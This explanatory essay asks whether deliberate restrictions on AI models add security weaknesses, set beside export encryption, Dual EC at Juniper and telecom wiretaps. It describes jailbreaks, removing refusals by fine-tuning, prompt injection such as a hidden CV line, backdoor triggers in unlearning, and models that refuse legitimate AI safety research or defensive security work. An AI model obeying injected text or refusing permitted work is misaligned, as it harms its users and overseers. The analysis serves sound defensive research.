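# Security risks from deliberately restricted capabilities in AI models

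## What it means to restrict a model, and when a restriction is a security weakness

A capability restriction is any deliberate measure that makes an AI model less able to do a class of tasks or more likely to refuse them. Developers mainly restrict large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, in fields where the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders, such as hacking and biology. The most common form is a chatbot declining to answer a question. Some developers now also try to limit the skill itself. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to reduce certain cybersecurity skills while training Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, removed cyber-related material from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking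 ability in new Kimi model*.

The security question is whether a restriction can itself help an attacker. People can get around restrictions, but a restriction can also cause harm that would not have happened without it. These two problems are easily confused, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a restriction changes inside or around the model.

### How a model gets its abilities

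A language model is a neural network made up of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Text enters at the first layer, each later layer does arithmetic on the output of the one before, and the last layer predicts the next word. The weights determine how the model behaves. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes two stages in which developers set them.

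In pretraining, the developer starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of books, articles and web pages. After enough English text, for example, the model will put "years" after "four score and seven". Predicting that much text well requires a good deal of the information in it, so the weights come to hold grammar, chemistry, programming and much else. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Rescorla estimates that initial training costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and that later fine-tuning costs relatively little. If a developer adds a restriction by fine-tuning, an outsider who obtains the weights can therefore often afford to remove it.

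Developers do not add a model's abilities one at a time. Rescorla lists translation, summarising documents and discovering software vulnerabilities among the things that current models do, and notes that many items on the list come from the general model without specific tuning. There is no separate hacking component that developers could remove. Presumably much the same weights help a model find bugs whether the aim is to fix them or to exploit them.

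The difference between having an ability and showing it also matters. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define both informally in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits an ability if its answers are good across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt gets it to exhibit it. A reasonable prompt does not supply the ability itself, so it can ask the model to act as a professional translator but cannot include a French-English dictionary. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt that brings it out may exist but not have been found yet. Their definition of possessing an ability also leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring back, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can do that fine-tuning.

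### Where a restriction can sit

Data filtering comes earliest in a model's development. The developer leaves material on a subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology relevant to weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version used a small text classifier to select which flagged documents to drop at a late stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data, and an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. The stricter version removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, so excluding the dangerous material also meant losing a lot of other biology. The filtered models resisted long attempts to train the subject back in, but they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

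A developer who decides to restrict a model after training it can use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge or skills the model already has. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training objective as a sum of two terms. One term trains the model to respond uselessly to the material it should forget, for example by scrambling its internal state or answering "I don't know". The other trains it to keep its behaviour on everything else, and the developer chooses the balance between the two. It is doubtful that this removes anything. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) reports that a simple linear readout of a model's internal states can still recover information about the "forgotten" data after apparently successful unlearning.

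Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests that it is able to fulfil, and does not aim to remove the capability. It often causes false refusals, in which the model declines a legitimate request. The Decoder, drawing on Anthropic's documentation, reports that Opus 4.7 refused to help in 33% of simulated AI safety research tasks, compared with 88% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

A password lock is training that makes a model perform poorly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their model on a much weaker model's answers for prompts without the password and on good answers for prompts with it. They intended the lock as a test bed for auditors who look for hidden abilities, not for use in a product. A password lock closely resembles a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger (a particular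 word, string or circumstance). It differs from the usual backdoor in that the model's owner plants the trigger, rather than an attacker, and the hidden behaviour is competence rather than something harmful.

The last option leaves the model unchanged and adds a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them. Instead of refusing a blocked request, the system can pass it to a weaker model, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does with certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

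| Restriction | What the developer changes | Is the ability still in the weights? | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The training data, before the model exists | Largely not | Someone with the weights, the missing material and the patience for long training; for a single conversation, anyone who pastes the material in |
| Training that lowers a skill, including unlearning | The weights of a finished model | Often, at least in part | Anyone able to fine-tune the model |
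| Refusal training | The weights, so that the model declines | Yes | Anyone with the weights; for a single answer, a user who finds the right wording |
| Password lock | The weights, so that performance depends on a password | Yes | Whoever has the password, and usually anyone able to fine-tune the model |
| Safety classifier | Nothing in the model | Yes, untouched | The operator of the service; anyone who runs the weights without the classifier |

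The last column depends mostly on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them secret and lets customers reach the model only through a website or a programming interface, so customers can do little to get around a restriction except change the wording of their requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have to run the classifier. Refusal training is part of the weights, so removing it takes tampering, which means changing a model's weights to undo a restriction. Rescorla describes this as relatively straightforward with current models, with minimal loss of function, and notes that versions of popular open-weight models without refusals already circulate widely. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, so its restrictions also have to withstand methods developed later.

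### Failed restrictions and added weaknesses

A restriction fails when somebody bypasses or undoes it, and the attacker then gets at most what the unrestricted model would have given. Attackers can do this by tampering with the model or by using a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have prevented. Sometimes a restriction fails without any effort from the attacker. In tests published by NIST, the American standards agency, its AI centre CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. This failure matters to anyone who relied on those safeguards, but a Kimi K3 without them would have attempted the same work.

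An added weakness is a harm that would not exist if the same model were unrestricted. For example, a lock on a fire door adds a weakness if it traps people in a fire, but not if a burglar picks it, because the owner is then no worse off than with no lock.

The difference matters because an attack's high success rate does not show whether it bypassed a restriction or exploited a weakness that the restriction added. A jailbreak can work every time and still give an attacker nothing that an unrestricted model would not. A restriction can add a weakness in at least five ways, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

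An attacker may trigger a restriction against a legitimate user. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that a short, harmless-looking piece of text in a user's prompts could make Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety classifier, block over 97% of ordinary requests. The classifier plainly causes this harm, because without it the attacker would have nothing to trigger. However, the attacker in this experiment knew the classifier's weights and could already insert text into the victim's requests. Someone with that access could also do other damage to a model with no safeguards, so the 97% figure overstates how much the classifier adds to the attacker's options. Malware could target a defender in the same way, by carrying text meant to make an AI analyst refuse to examine it.

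A restriction may also worsen a model's output on unrelated subjects. Dang and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge exam and replaced one of the wrong options with a term from the subject that the models had unlearned. The question and the right answer stayed the same, but the unlearned models often missed it. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by an average of 23.3 points for one family of unlearning methods and 43.3 for another. Dang and colleagues explain this by comparing unlearning to planting a backdoor. In their account, training ties the words of the forbidden subject to a garbled internal state, so one such word disrupts how the model processes the text around it. Routine testing would have missed the problem in the family with the smaller drop, which stayed within two points of the original model on eight standard tests without such words.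 Of all the cases here, this one best fits the definition of an added weakness, because the researchers could compare the unlearned models with the original. The models tested were small, with seven or eight billion weights, and the results don't show how badly larger models would be affected.

Someone may hold a hidden means of unlocking. *Forgetting to Forget*, *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) in full citation, is

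 a study of how this can happen with unlearning. A person who tampers with the process can produce a model that passes the standard checks for forgetting and still gives up the knowledge when a trigger appears. At first sight that is only a failed restriction, since the holder of the trigger gets no more than the unrestricted model would have given. But everyone else has lost the ability and believes that the holder has lost it too. With the unrestricted model, attacker and defender would at least have had the same tool.

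Restricting a model may reveal what the developer removed, giving an attacker information that the unrestricted model alone would not. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model without the unwanted data so that no trace of it should remain. An attacker who can compare the old and new versions can use the differences to infer what was removed. On one benchmark, an attacker could recover 10.1% of the removed passages word for word from the old version of Phi-1.5, a small model, and 22.4% with both versions. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 38.4% and 43.8%, a much smaller gain. The attacker must know the first half of each passage and must have kept the old version or its outputs, which is easy enough with open weights.

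Finally, people may rely on a restriction that does not hold. Suppose a company puts an unlearned model into a public product without a safety classifier, because a benchmark indicated that the dangerous knowledge was gone. If the knowledge comes back, the company is worse off than if it had known the knowledge was still there and guarded against it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) warns that checking only the unlearned model's answers may give "a false sense of unlearning quality", and *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, found that small, harmless changes to the test questions could expose knowledge that a model had supposedly lost. Neither paper documents a company that was harmed by trusting such a score.

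### The comparison test

A restriction adds a security weakness if it leads to harm that would not occur with the same model, users and attacker but no restriction. If the attacker does just as well against the unrestricted model, the restriction has failed but has not added a weakness. When the harm depends on what people believe, as with the company that skipped its classifier, the comparison has to be with a model that everyone knows is unrestricted. Otherwise people would place the same mistaken trust in both models, and the comparison would miss the harm that trust causes.

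This narrow test does not settle whether a restriction is worth having. A classifier could stop many dangerous requests and also let a vandal lock a hospital out of its own system. The lockout would be an added weakness however much good the classifier did elsewhere. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic concedes that harmless requests sometimes trigger Fable 5's classifiers. The unrestricted model would have answered those requests. Most of these false refusals are a nuisance, but they become a security matter when an attacker can provoke them or when the refused work was defensive, such as a security team's test of its own network.

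Researchers can properly compare restricted and unrestricted versions of small open-weight models, as Dang and colleagues did. Such comparisons are rare for commercial models, largely because developers withhold the unrestricted version. Fable 5 would make a good subject, since Anthropic describes it and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that they differ only in how Fable 5 handles certain subjects. Only Fable 5 is public, but official testers sometimes get more access. According to TechInformed, the tests of Kimi K3 compared it with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were switched off, though the public versions keep them on. Those tests measure how capable the unrestricted models are. To find a weakness that the restriction adds, testers would need both versions and tasks on which the restriction might do harm.

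Comparing neighbouring versions of a product is a poor way to isolate the effect of a restriction. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. It also came with new safeguards that block risky requests. If the two versions handle security work differently, the cause could be the attempt to lower Opus 4.7's cyber skills, its general gain in programming or the blocking. It is also unclear how far the attempt succeeded. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

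Data filtering is also expensive to test, because the comparison requires training a second, otherwise identical model from scratch without the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues could do this at 6.9 billion weights, but few could do it at the size of a leading commercial model. Moonshot published a rough comparison, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored lower on the company's internal cyber benchmark than a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. Nobody has independently verified the scores, and they measure only the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The benchmark did not test whether the filtered model also writes less secure code or overlooks flaws that the unfiltered version would have reported.

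## What happened when conventional systems were deliberately weakened

There are few proper comparisons of restricted and unrestricted AI models, but conventional software has a longer record. Governments have pushed companies to weaken security products since at least the early 1990s, and researchers later traced the consequences of some of those decisions. This section covers export-grade encryption, the Dual EC random number generator and the wiretapping systems inside telephone networks. The evidence is good for the first two and thin for the third.

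### Export-grade encryption

When a browser opens a secure web page, it and the website agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt what they send. The protocol for this is TLS, whose earlier versions were called SSL. Netscape invented SSL in the early 1990s, when the United States restricted the strength of encryption that companies could distribute abroad. RSA, a common method of setting up the secret key, was limited to 512-bit keys. According to Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), the theory was that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, could break such keys while they stayed good enough for commercial use. Because American servers had to work with browsers with either strong or weak encryption, the designers added a negotiation step in which the two sides would choose the best method they both supported.

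The United States relaxed the rules in 2000, and the next version of TLS dropped the weak methods, but many servers kept supporting them. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) cites an internet-wide scan that found export-grade RSA on more than 25% of secure web servers in 2015. Green gives a figure of 36.7% for the 14 million sites whose certificates browsers trusted.

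Modern browsers no longer asked for export-grade keys. But when Beurdouche and colleagues tested how TLS software reacts to messages that arrive when they shouldn't, several widely used programs accepted a 512-bit key they had never requested. An attacker positioned between browser and server could therefore get the weak key from the server and make the browser use it. The attack, which the researchers called FREAK, worked against most mobile browsers and most desktop ones.

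The attacker still had to break the key. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, and by 2015 the job took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing, according to Green. That would be too slow for a single connection, but many servers generated one export key at startup and reused it until they restarted. An attacker who broke the key once could compromise every vulnerable connection they intercepted before the restart. The team demonstrated this on the NSA's website.

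FREAK depended on a bug in the browser, but *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) traced a second attack, Logjam, to a flaw in the TLS protocol itself, which even correctly written browsers followed. Logjam is therefore harder to blame on a browser bug rather than on the export rules.

Logjam concerns Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another way for two parties to agree on a secret over an open line. Both parties use a public prime number *p* and a public number *g*. One picks a secret *a* and sends the remainder of *g*ᵃ after division by *p*. The other picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder of *g*ᵇ. Each can then compute the remainder of *g*ᵃᵇ, which becomes the shared secret. An eavesdropper has to work backwards from one of the numbers sent to *a* or *b*, which gets harder as *p* gets larger. The export rules capped *p* at 512 bits. When a server sent export-grade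 numbers, its signature did not cover which method it had chosen, so an attacker could pass the numbers off to the browser as ordinary ones.

Most of the computation needed to break such an exchange depends only on the prime *p*, and many servers used the same primes. In a later version of the paper, Adrian and colleagues (2019) report that two primes covered 92.3% of the popular sites that supported the export method. They spent a week of computation on each prime, using thousands of processor cores for part of it. After that, they could break a single connection in a median of 70 seconds. By 2017, newer software and hardware had reduced the week of computation to about two days.

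Their measurements also allow something close to the comparison test. Of 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular domains, about 45,100, or 8.4%, were vulnerable to an attacker who could break 512-bit exchanges and force connections to use them. Without the ability to force a downgrade, the same attacker could have read typical connections to only 118 sites, so nearly all of the exposure came from the leftover weak mode. Among mail servers using one common form of encryption, 14.8% were vulnerable.

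The NSA had wanted to read foreigners' traffic in the 1990s, but fifteen years after the rules changed, the people at risk were anyone with a current browser. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) likewise argues that the regulations damaged protocol design enough to harm users of modern cryptography. However, the published work on FREAK and Logjam consists of demonstrations and scans. Neither team reports that criminals or spies used the attacks on real users, so the work shows that users were vulnerable but not that their data was stolen.

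### Dual EC and the Juniper intrusion

Encryption keys are generated from random numbers, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. The NSA designed Dual EC, a method of generating such numbers, and NIST adopted it as one of several approved options. Dual EC is a cleaner example than short keys because exploiting its weakness requires a specific secret value. As far as anyone has publicly shown, people without that value gain nothing from knowing that the weakness exists.

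The generator uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret internal number *s*. At each step it multiplies both points by *s*, releases most of one coordinate of *sQ* as its random output, and keeps the same coordinate of *sP* as the next value of *s*. Anyone who knows the number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *sP*, which reveals the next internal number and lets them predict all later output. Because the output omits a little of the coordinate, an eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do easily. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this weakness in 2007. Reporting in 2013 on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately built it in.

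Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to its NetScreen devices in 2008. Companies used these devices for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices or from remote staff. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that the Pentagon, a major customer, made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts, and that Juniper's engineers knew of the suspected backdoor. The article's sources were a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees, all unnamed. The Pentagon declined to discuss its relationship with the company.

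As precautions, Juniper replaced the standard *Q* with its own and meant to pass the output of Dual EC through a second generator before using it. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues reverse-engineered the software for *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). Their shorter account, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), reports that a programming error kept the second generator from ever running, so the devices put out raw Dual EC numbers. The same 2008 release also lengthened a random number that the devices sent openly at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the minimum of 26 that an eavesdropper needs. The laboratory that certified the product missed all of this.

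Juniper has never explained how it chose its *Q*, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew the matching *d*. In 2012, someone broke into the company's systems and replaced *Q* with a value of their own, and Juniper then shipped the altered software to its customers until December 2015. The intruder did not need to steal the original *d*, because replacing *Q* was enough. To check that this would work, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a *Q* whose *d* they knew, and decrypted VPN connections from recorded traffic.

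Bloomberg attributes the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to attribution without conclusive evidence. NetScreen's customers included telecommunications companies and American military agencies, so the department that reportedly demanded the algorithm was among those exposed. No victim other than Juniper had come to light by 2021, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because Juniper told customers they had no way to find out whether anyone had read their VPN traffic.

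Dual EC did not create the intruder's access to Juniper's code, but it made the spying easier and much harder to detect. An intruder who can rewrite a company's software could presumably plant a backdoor in a product that has none, and someone did that at Juniper by inserting a master password that gave administrator access. But Checkoway and colleagues argue that building a decryption backdoor from scratch usually takes a series of invasive changes, which people at the company might notice. With Dual EC in place, the intruder changed little more than one constant, and the resulting numbers still passed every test for randomness. Using the password also meant logging in, which left at least a small record, whereas an eavesdropper with the right *d* only had to listen.

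Juniper was slow to remove Dual EC. After the Snowden reports, NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator, but Juniper kept it and published a note explaining why it considered its devices safe. When the company later discovered the intrusion, it at first only restored its original *Q*. It committed to removing the generator after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

### Wiretapping systems and Salt Typhoon

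A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires American telephone carriers to be able to tap a customer's communications when a court orders it. Unlike export-grade encryption, the systems carriers built to comply are still in daily use. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon may have had access to these systems for months or longer.

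Officials have confirmed part of this. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The agencies did not say in the statement that the hackers had entered through the wiretapping systems or used them to listen to calls.

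The case therefore shows much less than people often claim. A carrier holds call records whether or not it can tap calls for the police, and an intruder deep in its network may have other ways to listen. In August 2025, American agencies and foreign partners published an advisory describing overlapping activity that relied on known flaws in routers and similar equipment. The copied law enforcement information is the part of the breach most plausibly tied to lawful interception, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn whom the authorities are watching. Unlike in the other two cases, real people lost private information, but it is not publicly established how much of that loss the wiretapping requirement caused.

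### The argument over built-in access

*Keys under doormats* (Abelson et al., 2015), written by fifteen specialists in computer security or related fields, makes the general case against requiring such access in new products. It argues that the requirement would force developers to give up good practices, such as deleting encryption keys as soon as a conversation ends. The requirement would also make systems more complex, and every new feature can interact with the others in ways nobody has tested. Whoever held the keys for the authorities would become a target, because a single break-in there could expose a great many people.

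FREAK and Logjam fit the point about complexity well. The harm to modern browsers came mostly from the code that let strong and weak methods coexist, where mistakes went unnoticed for years. The weak methods did little damage by themselves. Juniper fits the point about targets, though the attacker targeted the weakened mechanism itself rather than a stored key.

Since 2014, American law enforcement officials have warned that they are "going dark", meaning that encryption makes communications unreadable even when a court has approved the interception. They want lawful access without encryption that anyone can break. In principle, a system can be open only to the holder of a key, an idea that the NSA calls NOBUS, for "nobody but us". The Clipper chip of 1993 was an attempt at this, with a copy of each encryption key itself encrypted with another key known to the government. In October 2020,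 the US Justice Department and its British and Australian counterparts again asked companies for "reasonable, technically feasible solutions".

Supporters of access systems can fairly object to the historical evidence. Export-grade encryption was weak against anybody with enough computing power, which is not what they propose, and Juniper's safeguard failed because of poor programming. A list of failures also leaves out any crimes that access helped to solve. But Juniper is a problem for NOBUS in particular, because the design depended on one secret and the intruder got around it without learning that secret. Checkoway and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a new access system should have to show that nobody could subvert it in the same way. Abelson and colleagues likewise wanted a concrete technical proposal before taking the demand for access seriously, according to an extract in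 Statewatch's *SURVEILLANCE*.

The two sides also disagree about how much the police would lose without built-in access. In a short version of *Keys Under Doormats*, Neumann and colleagues recall that officials predicted similar losses in the 1990s. The attempts to regulate the internet failed, and law enforcement found more effective ways to obtain far more data. This shows that the earlier warnings were overstated, but it doesn't settle whether the current ones are.

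### What an AI model would have to share with these cases

In the two well-documented cases, a weak mode remained available after its purpose had ended, people other than its intended users could access it, and the product's own customers bore the risk. These cases are evidence against restricting an AI model only if the restricted model shares those features.

The restriction would have to stay in use after the reason for it had gone, or after people had stopped checking it. This is easy to imagine with open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. The operator of a closed model can change or remove a safety classifier at any time, although Juniper's case shows that a company may not remove something even when it can. Age is the least important condition. It prolongs the exposure and gives attackers time to improve, but the NetScreen devices were vulnerable to anyone with the right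 *d* from the day Juniper shipped them.

An outsider would also have to be able to reach the restriction and exploit it. Text that makes a classifier block a victim's ordinary requests would qualify if an attacker could insert it into those requests. So would a hidden trigger that someone other than the developer could discover or replace. Password locks and the cryptographic backdoors that researchers have designed for models most closely resemble Dual EC, because only people with a secret can use the hidden behaviour. An ordinary jailbreak does not meet this condition, because it is only a failure of the restriction.

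Most restrictions would fail the condition that the harm must fall on the model's legitimate users and exceed what they would have suffered without the restriction. Encryption exists to protect the people who use it, so weakening it exposes them directly. A chatbot's ability to write attack software does not normally protect its user, and a refusal to write it does not make that user's bank account easier to rob. A restriction can, however, harm someone who relies on the model for protection. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check its software for flaws, and training meant to reduce the model's hacking skill also makes it miss flaws that the unrestricted version would have caught. The hospital is then in much the same position as someone using a vulnerable browser in 2015.

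## How learned models differ from conventional software

Developers usually deal with a risky feature in a program by removing it. Suppose a company's software for managing office printers includes a remote-login service that few customers use and intruders have begun to abuse. The developers delete the code for the service and rebuild the program. They then check that the program no longer responds to login requests and run their ordinary tests to see whether printing still works. No login request will let an intruder in, however it is worded, because the code that acted on such requests is gone.

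Suppose a company wants its coding model to stop writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in other software to break into it. The developers have no exploit-writing code to delete. They can't be sure that a change to the model has succeeded, and it may affect the model's other work. If they have published the weights, anyone with a copy can try to reverse the change.

### Attack and repair share skills

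To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake and work out which input would trigger it. It has to take much the same steps before it can write a patch. Training that damages a model's ability to write exploits may therefore also damage its ability to write patches.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models could exploit and repair the same 209 publicly disclosed memory-handling flaws. Each model received the same crash information for both tasks. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the observable signs of the exploit, and a repair succeeded if the patched program could be built and those signs disappeared. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 and 120, and GPT-5.3-Codex at 161 and 175.

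Skill at attacking flaws and skill at repairing them clearly overlap, but a model that is worse at one isn't always equally worse at the other. GPT-5.3-Codex managed 40 fewer attacks than GPT-5.5 but only three fewer repairs, which is roughly what a developer would want from a restriction. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone could produce such a gap on purpose. The gap can also favour the attacker. On 20 flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, Opus 4.7 succeeded at every attack but only 11 repairs. A restriction that lowered both skills equally would make it even worse at repairs.

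Leaving material out of the training data has a similar drawback. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, warns that this may make a model worse at detecting harmful content. A model trained on little attack code may not recognise it in a file that a security team asks it to check.

### Refusals hold at a rate

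Ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote. The rules contain mistakes, but as Rescorla explains, the software's behaviour is largely predictable in normal use. A model instead generalises from examples. It may respond badly to a new input that closely resembles its training examples, and it may give different answers to the same prompt. A printer program without a login service rejects every login request, while a model trained to refuse exploit requests refuses only some of them.

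A high refusal rate protects less well against a persistent attacker than it seems to. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of getting past the refusals, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 99% refusal rate, *p* is 0.01, and an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal, which raises the odds, or the model may repeat the same refusal, which lowers them. The developer of a closed model can also ban the account long before the hundredth attempt.

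Vassilev and colleagues describe two reasons why jailbreaks work, neither of which is a coding error that a programmer could find and correct. Refusal training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model can process some requests that don't resemble any it learned to refuse. The model has also learned to follow instructions, and an attacker can use that tendency to overcome its refusals.

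Models also refuse legitimate requests. Rescorla notes that these false refusals give people a reason to try again with a prompt that pushes the model to comply, such as a claim that they will lose their job if it doesn't help. This makes misuse harder to spot, because repeated rewording could come from an attacker or from an engineer with a legitimate request.

### Instructions and data arrive together

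A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in the material, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to assess a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to approve it.

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor to a website types text into a form and the site's database runs it as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. He agrees that both attacks come from confusing data with instructions, but says the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised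 queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never runs the text. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers already put markers between the user's instructions and outside material, but Rescorla reports that these are not enough to prevent the confusion. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

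Companies that build products on a model often write their restrictions into the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The model reads these restrictions in the same stream of text as the conversation, so an attacker's instructions can compete with them.

Outsiders can also use the shared channel to stop a model from helping its user. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which planted instructions forbid a model from using a tool such as web search. This doesn't count as a weakness added by restriction, because an unrestricted model could obey the same instructions. It would count if the planted text resembled a forbidden subject and so triggered a trained refusal or a safety classifier.

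### Weights are unreadable

Outside researchers found the altered constant at Juniper by taking the company's software apart. Nobody can do the same with a model. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), weights aren't clearly linked to behaviour the way source code is. An inspector can't search the weights for the part that writes exploits, or for a password that unlocks it.

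Zingg and colleagues consider models released with their weights, training data and training code. Even this much openness can't fully solve the problem. The data is too vast for anyone to inspect thoroughly, and a malicious developer could hide a backdoor in a few documents. Repeating the training would not confirm that the published data and code produced the model, because current methods produce different weights each time, and very few organisations could afford it. Researchers have found ways to verify the training of models with about a billion weights, but these are not yet efficient enough for the leading models. Developers can also train a model inside protected hardware that certifies which computations it ran, but users must then trust whoever vouches for the hardware, usually the maker of the processor.

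When a developer says that it filtered hacking material out of the training data, an outsider can test the model but can't confirm that the filtering was complete or that the developer added nothing else. The tests also may not cover the version people use. Many users run quantised models, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which an attacker prepared a model that seemed harmless at full precision but became harmful when someone quantised it by a common method.

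Conventional software is also hard to verify. Rescorla notes that much of it is closed source and that even open code is very hard to check, and a certification laboratory missed the problems at Juniper. But an investigator who suspects a program can usually find the responsible code with enough time and skill. Investigators who suspect a model can look for unusual patterns in its internal activity or retrain part of it, but neither method would prove that an ability is absent.

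### Patching and retraining

When a restriction on a model fails, the developer can try several repairs, but all of them have wider effects than a typical software patch.

| Repair | What else it may change | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to a conventional program | Mainly functions that depend on the changed code | Owners who install it |
| New or stricter safety classifier | Which legitimate requests get through | Everyone using the developer's own service |
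| Further fine-tuning, including unlearning | Potentially any behaviour, because the weights are shared | Users of the hosted model, and owners who replace their downloaded copy |
| Retraining on different data | All behaviour to some degree | Users of the hosted model, and owners who replace their downloaded copy |

Zingg and colleagues conclude that models have no simple and robust equivalent of a patch. Unlearning and safety fine-tuning are fairly cheap, but attackers can often bypass or undo them. A robust repair would probably require retraining the model, which is expensive.

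Even changes that take little work can have unexpected effects. Rescorla gives the example of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" after attempts to make it less "woke". Those attempts were meant to change its tone, not to fix a security flaw, but fixing a flaw by fine-tuning also adjusts weights that the rest of the model uses. Vassilev and colleagues add that making an AI system more resistant to attack can make it less accurate, and they recommend measuring both together. Developers who fixed the printer program would mostly retest the functions near the change, but after retraining a coding model they would have to test its programming, its repair work and every restriction that had previously held.

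Software patches can also fail. In another experiment, Heldt and colleagues had AI models defend programs against attack and kept testing after a defender had stopped the first exploit. A different exploit worked in 92 of 524 test periods. Some tests ran while repairs were still in progress, and many came from the same sessions, so the figures don't give a general failure rate for patches. They do show that stopping one attack is weak evidence of a repair, in programs as well as in models. But programs have the advantage that a developer can trace a surviving exploit to the lines of code that allow it.

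### After the weights are public

A company can't recall old copies of an ordinary program or published model weights, so in both cases a fix depends on users installing it. A business running vulnerable software has a good reason to install a patch, because the flaw puts the business itself at risk. But someone who downloaded a model to write exploits has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses to write them.

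A restriction on an open-weight model therefore mainly affects the people who leave it in place. They experience any false refusals and lost skills, while an attacker with modest resources can train the restriction away. Honest users could remove it too, but they may not know it is causing a problem, or they may be using another company's product and have no access to the weights.

Developers of closed models face a milder version of the same problem. Some let customers fine-tune a hosted model without downloading it, which Vassilev and colleagues list as another way to remove refusals. They also report that attackers can develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model, whose weights they can see, and then use it against a closed one. One company's open-weight release can therefore make the refusals of another company's closed model easier to bypass.

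### What still works around the model

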